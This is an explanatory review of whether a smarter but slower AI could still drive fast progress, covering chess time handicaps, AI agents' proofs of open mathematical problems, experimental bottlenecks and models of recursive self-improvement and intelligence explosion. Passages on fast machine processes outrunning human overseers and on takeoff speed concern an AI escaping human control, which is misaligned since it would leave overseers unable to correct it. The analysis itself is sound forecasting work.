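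Another commenter objects that people also play better with more time. In correspondence chess, players can think for days about a single move, and the commenter believes that strong players gained more from this than the programs of the 1990s did. Those programs searched huge numbers of possible moves, which multiply with every step ahead, while a strong player examined only the most important lines and could follow them much further. Extra time also helped a program little once it had filled the computer's memory, which might be only 16 megabytes. If this is right, a human expert with equal time would have beaten such a program, however long they both had. Neither side cites match results.

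Erdil's example holds if only the program gets extra time, but that makes "better but slower" easy to achieve. A program that searched every continuation to the end of the game would play perfect chess given enough time and memory. Superhuman chess would then have existed since someone first wrote down this method. A slow superintelligence should presumably be able to beat people who have as long to think as it does, which the programs of 1997 probably could not do.

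Erdil also suspects that the way people describe progress hides slow successes. When Go programs played like good amateurs, people said that computers could not yet match the best players, but they could equally have said that computers played superhuman Go extremely slowly. A third commenter finds no example of machines reaching human level at something by taking extra time and then failing to become much faster than people within a couple of decades. The commenter adds that this speedup was almost guaranteed while chips became orders of magnitude faster every 20 years. If chips improve less in future, machines could stay slow for longer after reaching human level.

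### Long runs on open mathematical problems

Unsolved mathematical problems are a fairer test than chess, because people have already had far more time to work on them than machines have. The most famous case is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. The company's agents wrote roughly 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, and putting the proof into Lean took another 17 hours.

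If 10,000 agents worked throughout, each wrote about 13 million tokens, at 41 tokens a second. That speed is ordinary for 2026, so the quick result did not come from unusually fast agents. At 380 words a minute, Steinhardt's preferred rate for human thought, one person would need about 2,100 working years to think as many words as all the agents wrote.

OpenAI's agents also solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours. The Navier–Stokes problem took around 180 times as many agent-hours but less than twice as many hours on the clock. Some of the work still had to happen in sequence. OpenAI gave the Euler solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, and if both groups started together, those agents had it for only about the last 38 hours. The company's staff also moved agents over from other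 problems, passed ideas between groups and switched to a newer version of the model partway through, so the 88 hours were not one uninterrupted thought by a single system.

Mathematicians had worked on the question for roughly 90 years, about 9,000 times as long as the agents had. But the agents could look up what people had learned in that time, and mathematicians were already nearing an answer, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

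A problem can also stay open for decades because few people work on it. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. The proof builds on techniques the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says he believes ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

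A better comparison is with the time people would have needed if they had started from what mathematicians knew in August 2026. Nobody knows how long that would have been, but even one more year would have been 100 times as long as OpenAI's agents took.

OpenAI is the only source for the 88 hours and the number of agents, but the Lean check gives mathematicians confidence that the proof is correct, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

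The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled". Its rules require a solution to be in print for at least two years before the institute will consider it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. OpenAI's proof lets an outside force act on the fluid, which the prize rules allow. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed a proof without any outside force but had not yet released all the data that others need to check it.

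Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he found with the company's model Claude. Two organisations that specialise in Lean have certified the proof. It is hard to use as a test of speed because Alpöge did part of the thinking himself. He explains in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* that he chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps.

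The Erdős runs are better evidence about time, because Adamczewski and Bloom measured the hours themselves and a separate program checked every proof. Astra's successes took between 5 and 84 hours. Erdős died in 1996, so mathematicians had at least 30 years to solve the same 68 problems, most of which had received a lot of attention. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

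These systems were slower than an ordinary chatbot but faster than the mathematicians who had tried the problems before them, so none was better than people but slower. The comparison can't be made for problems that remain open, because neither people nor machines have solved them.

Mathematicians might still have preferred a slower result from OpenAI. They found the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper very hard to learn from, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that it was "not written for humans". If the agents had spent another 88 hours rewriting it so that people could follow it, the whole project would have taken just over a week.

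## Experiments, construction and people that faster thought must wait for

A computer can search for a mathematical proof and check it without waiting for anything outside the machine. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) expects fields like mathematics to speed up first for this reason. In most other research, somebody has to grow cells, run an instrument or put up a building before the next round of thinking can start. Such a project can take years even if the mind directing it thinks very quickly.

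### Thinking time and waiting time

A project can take ten years because the mind working on it is slow, or because a fast mind spends most of that time waiting. The total time is the same, but faster thought would shorten the project more in the first case. By Amdahl's law, waiting limits the gain from faster thought just as serial work limits the gain from extra processors. If half of a ten-year project is waiting, doubling the speed of thought cuts it to 7.5 years, and infinitely fast thought cuts it to five.

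Although waiting limits the gains from faster thought, slower thought can still delay a project by years. If a ten-year project is half thinking and half waiting, a mind that thinks at a tenth of the original speed would need 55 years to finish it. Even if 90 percent of the ten years were waiting, it would need 19. The delay is smaller if the mind can plan the next experiment while the current one runs.

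Design can take up very little of the time needed to develop a vaccine. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 2 |
| Making the first doses and preparing a trial | 63 |
| Smaller trials, up to the start of the large one | 133 |
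| Trial with 30,000 volunteers, and review of the results | 144 |

Infinitely fast designers would have saved two days. Designers who thought 100 times more slowly would have delayed the vaccine by more than six months. (The two days drew on years of earlier research, which included plenty of both thinking and waiting.)

Some of the other 340 days could have been avoided. In the large trial, volunteers had their second dose four weeks after the first, and researchers counted infections from two weeks after that, so each volunteer needed at least six weeks. Then the researchers had to wait for enough people to catch the virus, which would have taken less time with more volunteers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that regulators should arguably have approved vaccines of this type in about two months. That would have left less than three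 weeks for everything beyond the six-week minimum.

Most drugs take much longer. According to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026), making a compound takes days to weeks, testing whether it is toxic takes weeks to months, clinical trials take years, and observing long-term effects takes decades.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

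On his blog, The Technium, Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age, or how to build a fusion reactor, just by reading about past experiments and thinking about them. Amodei agrees that an instant transformation is impossible, but he also rejects the view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He lists five things that limit how much it could achieve:

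- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and machines run at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Small errors in predicting a chaotic system grow exponentially.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments can slow down or block a technology that works.
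- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and chips can hold only so many transistors.

Only some of these obstacles make a mind wait. If the errors in a forecast grow tenfold every day, measurements 1,000 times as precise extend it by only three days, and thinking longer would hardly help. This kind of complexity limits the quality of the answer for fast and slow minds alike. Missing data causes a wait only if someone can collect it.

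Amodei expects many of the limits to loosen over time. An AI system might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help physicists build a bigger accelerator sooner. He guesses that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years in five to ten, which is at least as fast on average. The difference is latency. If each treatment takes five year-long rounds of experiments, 1,000 teams could finish 1,000 treatments in five years, though none would be ready after the first year.

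*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also arrives at a tenfold speedup, but for a different reason. If 90 percent of scientific work is routine and AI makes that part almost instantaneous, the other 10 percent limits the speedup to tenfold. Unlike in the previous account, faster thought could raise this limit, because the remaining work is thinking. It consists of insights that build on one another, so adding more agents would not shorten it.

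Some of Amodei's own evidence points to a shortage of insight. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new measurement tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He also notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than it would if waiting for experiments were the main obstacle.

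Neither account is based on measurements of how scientists' time is split between thinking and waiting. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports a similar lack of direct evidence for AI research.

### Sensors, machines and overseers

A fast mind still has to observe the world and act on it. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Sandberg considers what happens when computation speeds up relative to everything else. Computing tasks take less and less time, which he calls "time compression" and expects to continue for many orders of magnitude.

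Signals already travel at or near the speed of light, so better networks can carry more data but can't deliver it much sooner. Sensor readings get noisier as they are taken faster. A camera that receives a million photons a second gets about 10,000 per frame at 100 frames a second, and the number varies randomly by about 1 percent. At 100,000 frames a second it gets about ten per frame, and the variation rises to about 30 percent. Machines are slower still. A processor that takes one step per nanosecond must wait 500 million steps for a robot arm that takes half a second to move. Smaller machines respond faster, and response time often shrinks in proportion to size. Sandberg concludes that fast computation helps small systems with strong signals more than large ones with weak, uncertain signals.

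Decisions also need information, so a mind that can decide instantly must still wait for next week's evidence or accept a greater risk of being wrong. Software testing has the same problem. If a fault appears about once a month in normal use, thinking harder about the test results won't make it appear sooner, although running 30 copies of the program at once would probably reveal it within a few days.

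People are often the slowest part of a process, and Sandberg worries about what happens when the rest becomes too fast for them. He calls a difference in speed between a process and whatever controls it a "cybernetic gap", and one between computation and the human world, where people decide what the process should aim for, an "ethical gap". In 2013, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War of 40 years earlier, because traders' programs had no time to check whether the news was current. Stock exchanges use automatic circuit breakers to halt trading when prices move too far, but these stop only the kinds of event their designers foresaw.

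Competition may push people out of such processes. An exchange moves only as fast as its slowest participant, so fast systems have a reason to deal mainly with each other. Governments can resist this by imposing delays, as some have considered for high-speed trading. DeBardeleben argues that science will still need people or institutions who can answer for a decision, however well machines reason. The wait for a project's approval is therefore partly a political choice, unlike the time a cell takes to divide.

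### A model of faster discovery

Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, uses a simulation to estimate how much intelligence speeds up research. An agent tests hypotheses one at a time. Some are productive, meaning that they improve its position, and confirming one can make others testable. The rest waste a test. The agent's intelligence is a number β (beta) between 0 and 1. With probability β it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share *r* of the hypotheses is productive, its chance of picking a productive one is:

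chance = β + (1 − β) × r

The intelligence multiplier is the time a less intelligent agent needs to make all the discoveries it can, divided by the time a more intelligent one needs. For a fixed set of hypotheses, it equals the ratio of the two agents' chances. Luuk compares an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 and a superintelligent one with β = 0.9. If half of the hypotheses are productive, their chances are 0.55 and 0.95, so the multiplier is about 1.7. If one in 20 is productive, the multiplier is about 6. As productive hypotheses become rarer, it rises toward an upper limit of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9.

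The table gives the average times from the simulation, in units of one quick test.

| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: 70% already known, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| The same, with three useless hypotheses per real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital: 10% already known, nine useless per real one | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
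| Digital, with approval delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical: each test takes 100 times as long | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In the easy scenario, the multiplier is only 1.8 because random choices often succeed, which leaves little wasted effort for intelligence to remove. Adding useless hypotheses raises the multiplier to 7.5 because the ordinary agent's time more than quadruples, while the superintelligent agent's time rises only slightly, from 12.2 to 13.1.

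Luuk argues that this creates a dilemma for fast takeoff. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when most hypotheses fail, and in physical research those are also the cases where each test tends to take a long time. A superintelligence could therefore be nine times as fast as people and still need years. He accepts that the dilemma is much weaker for purely digital work, where tests can be quick. Approval delays also slow the better agent more. In the digital scenario, they make it about five times slower and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times slower, because the better agent wasted so little time to begin with.

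The simulation doesn't specify how long a physical test takes, but the dilemma depends on it. If each test takes 100 days, the superintelligent agent needs 2.7 years and the ordinary one needs 24. If each test takes 100 hours, they need about six weeks and a year. The limit of 9 also depends on the values Luuk chose for β. When he gives the weaker agent a β of 0.009, the multiplier in the physical scenario reaches 55. Nobody has measured β for human scientists.

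Luuk calls the fixed length of each test the model's strongest assumption. A superintelligence might invent a quicker kind of test. He replies that it would first have to validate the new method by slower means. That is true, but it would have to do so only once. If ten tests take 100 days each, the project lasts 1,000 days. Spending 300 days on a method that shortens each test to ten days would cut the total to 400 days.

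The agents also run one test at a time. With enough laboratories, even an agent that chose at random could test every available hypothesis at once, as long as the tests didn't interfere with each other. The number of rounds of testing would then depend on how many discoveries have to build on earlier ones, and intelligence would make little difference.

Thinking takes no time in the model, but thinking time is easy to add. In the physical scenario, the superintelligent agent needs about ten tests and the ordinary one about 88. Even if the ordinary agent thought instantly, the superintelligent one could think for nearly eight times the length of a test before each test and still finish at the same time. If a test takes a month, that is almost eight months of thought before each one. A slow superintelligence could therefore be well suited to slow research, where a badly chosen experiment wastes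 far more time than a long period of thought takes.

### How a better mind could shorten the wait

A well-designed experiment can settle more than one question. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples carries a rare infection, each test takes a day, and a laboratory can run ten tests at once. Testing the samples individually takes up to 100 days. But the laboratory could give each sample a ten-digit binary number and prepare one mixture for each digit position, combining all the samples with a 1 in that position. After one day, the pattern of positive results gives the number of the infected sample. Luuk argues that richer experiments would add little because a perfect agent already needs almost the fewest tests possible, but that minimum assumes that each test settles only one hypothesis.

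Self-driving laboratories, in which an algorithm chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, offer some evidence of how much choosing experiments better can reduce the number needed. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies and found that the algorithms typically needed a sixth as many experiments as the method they were compared with to reach a given result. That method was most often choosing experiments at random, which a human scientist could easily beat, and many of the studies replayed old data instead of running new experiments. If the sixfold saving did hold for a project that spends half its time waiting for experiments run one after another, infinitely fast thought would make the project 12 times as fast, compared with twice as fast without the saving.

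Better ideas can also be easier to test. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work, since detecting a small benefit takes a large study. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many.

Running experiments in parallel removes queues. It helps most when the experiments don't depend on one another, which Amodei believes is true of many, perhaps most, of the big discoveries in biology. It doesn't make each experiment shorter, and it requires equipment. DeBardeleben points out that time on particle accelerators and telescopes is limited, and that some events can't be observed twice. He expects automated laboratories to help most where researchers can standardise samples and procedures, and less in fieldwork or at large facilities.

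Simulation can make some experiments unnecessary. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it can't replace most of them, because most of the necessary simulations would take far too much computation. But a simulation doesn't have to reproduce every atom to be useful. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, often gives in minutes what used to take months in a laboratory. It learned from shapes that laboratories had measured over decades. DeBardeleben expects simulations to rule out many candidates before anyone tests them, but only where researchers have checked the simulation against real measurements. Simulation therefore saves the most time on questions that resemble ones scientists have already answered.

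Construction is harder to shorten. The post argues that a superintelligence would need power plants, factories and raw materials, and that better building technology can't help until somebody has built it. If each factory could build a copy of itself in a year, going from one factory to 1,000 would take ten years.

One commenter replies that very small machines could copy themselves much faster, perhaps every 100 seconds. At that rate, one gram of them would become a million tonnes in a little over an hour. But the materials they need may be thinly spread. The commenter imagines them collecting uranium from the sea, and another commenter points out that a litre of seawater contains only about 3 micrograms, so each tonne would require a third of a cubic kilometre of water. Moving that much water takes time however small the machines are. Nobody has built such machines, and developing the first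 ones would presumably take many experiments.

Working at a smaller scale also can't answer every question about large, slow things. Amodei thinks AI could help double the human lifespan within five to ten years, but that people might not know by then that it had succeeded. Researchers could judge a drug within months if they found a blood marker that predicts lifespan. But to confirm that the marker still predicts lifespan in people who take the drug, they would have to wait for those people to grow old.

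## How the length of one round of self-improvement shapes the explosion

How long an AI system takes to build its successor depends on the time it spends thinking and waiting. In an intelligence explosion, each successor builds the next system, so a delay that recurs in every round also postpones the gains from later rounds, unlike a one-time delay in a single project. Models of the explosion differ widely in how they treat the length of a round, and the simplest ones leave it out.

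### Where speed enters Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's 2014 book describes the growth of a system's intelligence with a formula, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Speed of thought affects optimization power, because a researcher who thinks half as fast does half as much work per day unless each thought achieves more.

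How fast intelligence grows also depends on recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Hoffman considers three cases in which the system does nearly all the work on itself, so its optimization power equals its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, intelligence grows linearly, because the work gets harder as fast as the system gets better at it.

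Slower thought has the same effect as higher recalcitrance. Suppose recalcitrance is constant, but a system that is twice as intelligent thinks at half the speed. Its optimization power never rises, so its intelligence grows linearly instead of exponentially. If each doubling of intelligence reduces speed by only 30 percent, optimization power rises by 40 percent per doubling, and intelligence grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. If recalcitrance halves with each doubling, intelligence grows exponentially even if the system loses half its speed each time.

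Bostrom expects recalcitrance to hold steady or fall around human level. A project could buy more hardware, for instance, or let the system read everything people have written. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* doubts that such easy gains would still be available, because developers would probably have used them to reach human level.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objects that Bostrom gives no units for the quantities in the formula and never considers that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence. The second objection seems too strong, since *Superintelligence 6* reports that Bostrom expects diminishing returns on several routes to greater intelligence. But Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff does need recalcitrance to stay low until the system is superintelligent. Benthall thinks it could rise because a system would find the easy improvements first. He also argues that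 a system can't get much better at prediction just by rewriting itself. Its calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate or run faster than its hardware allows, so it would eventually need better hardware or more data. This shows that rewriting has a limit, though the limit could be far above human ability.

A speed-up also hastens further improvements only through the work it affects. In an example from *Superintelligence 6*, Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster. If its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, they save 0.05 percent of their working time, so Google makes its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast.

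### The halving argument

The best-known argument for a very fast explosion relies on speed alone. It goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) expected self-improving AI to arrive between 1991 and 2045. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky summarized the argument in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a 1996 message to a futurist mailing list.

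Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years. Then AI systems with human ability take over the engineers' work and run on the computers they improve. Their first doubling takes two years. After that they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year, the next six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds take twice as long as the first. The systems don't have to be cleverer than a person, only faster, so this explosion is the opposite of one driven by a slow superintelligence.

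Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown why computer power should double every two *subjective* years (years as the faster systems would experience them). Another message in the exchange answers only the first objection, arguing that more speed is enough once systems have reached human level. The second objection is harder to meet because, as Hoffman points out, chip makers seem to have put increasing resources into each improvement. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the rounds last 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, and the total rises from four years to eight. If each doubling takes twice as much work, every round lasts two years, so progress does not accelerate.

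Hanson also suggested that each step in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to make it. He thought people knew far too little to rule this out. Yudkowsky replied that ever-faster computers would more than make up for any such increase in difficulty. His argument holds only if faster computers don't become too hard to design and build.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed doesn't have to double each round for the total time to stay finite, as Toby Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose the first round takes 90 days. If the second generation is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times and the *n*th *n*² times, infinitely many rounds take about 148 days. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the total grows without limit, reaching 1.8 years after a thousand rounds and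 3.5 years after a million.

### The view from inside a speed-up

It is less clear whether a speed-up of this kind would count as an intelligence explosion. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If faster hardware speeds up the minds and their world equally, neither the inhabitants nor people outside see anyone become more intelligent. The inhabitants notice only that the real world, if they can see it, seems to slow down. People outside see the society speed up until they can no longer follow it, although for a while they could record it and play it back in slow motion.

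For AI research, the outside view matters more, because takeoff speed is measured in calendar time. A society that works 1,000 times as fast would still wait 30 calendar days for a 30-day real-world experiment, though the wait would last 82 years by its own clock.

Hutter also considers a mind that changes speed while its surroundings don't. A faster mind can think longer about each observation but has fewer observations to think about. A slower mind receives more information between decisions, so its decisions can be better informed, though less thoroughly reasoned. This partly compensates for a superintelligence's slowness, provided it has enough computing power to absorb the information.

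### The growth equation

Economists and AI researchers often describe self-improvement with one equation:

dA/dt = k × Aʳ

Here A is capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, and k is a constant. The exponent *r* determines how strongly existing capability speeds up further growth. Each doubling of A takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Growth | Time per doubling, compared with the one before | Ten doublings, if the first takes 90 days |
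|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line | Twice as long | 252 years |
| 0.5 | Between a straight line and exponential | 1.4 times as long | 18 years |
| 1 | Exponential | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.5 | Infinite at a finite date | 0.7 times as long | 298 days |
| 2 | Infinite at a finite date | Half as long | 180 days |

Doublings take longer and longer if *r* is below 1, and all take the same time if *r* is 1. If *r* is above 1, they get shorter so quickly that capability in the equation reaches infinity on a definite date (a finite-time singularity). The halving argument corresponds to *r* = 2.

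Ord explains how some recent models arrive at a value for *r*. They start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of research, which contains the exponent λ for the losses when researchers work side by side and another exponent, β, for how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, and A measures how efficiently they use it, then doubling A doubles the amount of AI labour. This gives:

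r = 1 + λ − β

Growth therefore accelerates whenever λ exceeds β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.1, and each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 90 days, capability would reach infinity after about 3.7 years.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. They find that the software has probably improved faster, which implies that progress would accelerate once AI systems did the research. They think the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically better ones within months, even without more hardware.

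Models of this type count the total amount of AI labour, so many slow copies can supply as much of it as a few fast ones. They also measure efficiency, not intelligence. Ord therefore says they describe an "efficiency explosion", and that nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion in this way. He regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on improving their intelligence. But it is not obvious how these models could represent a system that becomes more intelligent and slower at the same time.

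### Why a fixed round rules out a singularity

The growth equation assumes that every tiny gain in capability immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, a new AI system can't help with research until it is finished. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 m apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. People hardly notice such short steps, but a round of AI development can last months or years.

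Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time from one round of self-improvement to the next. If the generation time is fixed, a finite-time singularity is impossible however large the gains, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows with *r* = 2, fast enough to become infinite in 90 days if growth were continuous. If gains instead arrive only at the end of each 90-day round, capability rises to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and passes ten trillion after six rounds, or 540 days. It never becomes infinite, but each round multiplies it by far more than the round before, so it grows faster than any exponential.

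In the standard growth equation, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. A few other continuous equations allow faster-than-exponential growth without one. For example, if capability A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, it rises as an exponential of an exponential. Such equations cover a narrow range, but Ord shows that growth in rounds behaves this way whenever the gain per round rises more than in proportion to capability, unless the time per round shrinks towards zero.

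In Ord's model, a singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds take a finite total time, and capability to grow without limit. Capability can grow without limit even if each round adds the same amount, or an amount that shrinks slowly enough.

Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* as long as the first round, and each round multiplies capability A by 2 to the power A. This never produces a singularity. In the second, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 as long as the first round and adds only 1/*n* to capability, which does produce one. But if the first round takes 90 days and capability starts at 1, the first process passes 10⁶⁰⁰ after four rounds, or 188 days. The second takes nearly 25 years to reach infinity, and a year before that, capability is still only about 320. Whether a model contains a singularity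 is therefore a poor guide to how fast the change would be for people living through it.

### What ends the fastest phase

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could shrink to zero. An AI system could take seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions. But if the model itself stayed the same, such improvements would probably soon run out. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. AI could shorten all of these processes, but each probably has a minimum length.

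If generation time has a minimum, or floor, Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI systems take over, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential, until rounds reach the floor. If each round still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth is then exponential again, but at a much higher rate. If each round adds only a fixed amount, growth is linear. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

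The ceiling could be well below the best possible intelligence. Ord mentions limits on silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data, and adds that the first system might have flaws that stop the process even earlier.

How much a minimum round length slows the explosion depends on how long that minimum is. Suppose the first round takes 90 days, each round doubles capability, and each round takes half as long as the one before until rounds reach the minimum length.

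| Shortest possible round | Day the floor takes effect | Doublings in the following year | Days from the start to ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | Never | Unlimited by day 180 | 180 |
| 1 day | 179 | 365 | 182 |
| 10 days | 169 | 36 | 229 |
| 60 days | 90 | 6 | 630 |
| 90 days | 0 | 4 | 900 |

Every floor in the table rules out a singularity, but the height of the floor matters much more than its existence. A one-day floor delays the tenth doubling by only two days, while a 60-day floor delays it by well over a year. In the year after the floor takes effect, a 10-day floor allows 36 doublings, which multiply capability by about 69 billion if no ceiling stops them. A 60-day floor allows six, which multiply it by 64.

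Slower thought can raise the minimum length of a round. Suppose the 10-day minimum consists of eight days of experiments and two days of thinking. If a more intelligent system needs 26 times as long to think, the minimum rises to 60 days, and the number of doublings per year falls from 36 to six.

Even growth no faster than exponential could be hard to cope with. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

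### When a smarter but slower researcher is better

The example with the raised floor assumes that the slower system still only doubles capability in each round. A more intelligent researcher might achieve more per round, and one can compare the two effects with Ord's formula for doubling time:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(gain per round)

Here log₂(gain per round) is the number of times capability doubles in a round. A slower researcher can keep up only if that number increases in proportion to the length of the round.

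The table shows the gain per round that a slower researcher needs to match one who doubles capability every 90 days. In the second column, the whole round consists of thinking. In the third, thinking takes 30 days and waiting takes 60.

| How much slower the new researcher thinks | Gain needed if the round is all thinking | Gain needed if a third of it is thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4-fold | 2.5-fold |
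| 4 times | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| 10 times | 1,024-fold | 16-fold |
| 100 times | 10³⁰-fold | 17 billion-fold |

A better researcher could plausibly make up for a moderate loss of speed, especially if much of the round is spent waiting. A hundredfold loss looks hopeless to make up in either column. But these figures are for a researcher that works alone and waits as long as its predecessor did. Extra copies could recover some of the lost speed, and better-chosen experiments could shorten the wait.

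A developer also wouldn't have to use the slower system for everything. It could leave routine work to the faster predecessor, or keep using the predecessor alone if that gave a shorter doubling time. A new system that was too slow would then not reduce the pace of progress, though the predecessor might eventually run out of improvements it could find.

If every new system is slower than the last, progress can still speed up if the gains per round grow fast enough. Suppose the first round takes 90 days and each later round takes 1.5 times as long as the one before. Five rounds then take about three and a quarter years. If each round doubles capability, the total gain is 32-fold and growth keeps slowing, with the next doubling taking almost two more years. If the five rounds instead produce 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 doublings, capability doubles 31 times, a gain of about two billion-fold. The average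 time per doubling falls from 90 days in the first round to about 28 in the fifth, so growth is faster than exponential even though the systems keep getting slower. Nobody knows whether either pattern is realistic.

The two kinds of researcher would still produce different explosions. A sixteenfold jump every 360 days has the same average pace as a doubling every 90 days, but Ord warns that large jumps would give society less chance to learn from the harm that intermediate systems do.

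### Doubts about the models

All these calculations treat capability as a number that can double. Whether its growth looks exponential or linear depends on the scale used to measure it, as with chess ratings.

A singularity is less sensitive to this choice, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. But a singularity can disappear on a scale with a maximum. If an AI system makes mistakes less and less often, the average time between mistakes can rise to infinity, while the share of correct answers can only rise to 100 percent. Ord thinks time horizons, which measure AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, have a similar flaw. An infinite time horizon would mean that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, not that it was infinitely intelligent.

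Hutter makes the same point with chess. He gives perfect play a score of 1 and imagines programs that approach it at a steady rate. If one instead measures the same programs' intelligence as 1 / (1 − score), it goes to infinity. He finds the original scale more plausible. He also describes a formal measure of general intelligence that runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, numerical intelligence could never explode, but there might still be a great deal of room above people. Hutter doubts that people are near the top but can't rule it out.

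One can compare a slow researcher with a fast one without choosing a scale for research ability. For example, the slow researcher might finish a new system after 360 days. If the fast researcher would need more than 360 days to build one equally good at AI research, through however many rounds, the slow researcher is the better choice. In practice, a developer could only estimate this, since running both projects to the end would defeat the purpose of choosing.

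AI development also doesn't always happen in separate rounds. Developers can improve a model's tools or continue its training while they work on the next one. Ord accepts that some feedback loops have no clear generations. He describes a continuous version of his model in which the rate of progress depends on capability some time earlier, and a fixed delay still rules out a singularity.

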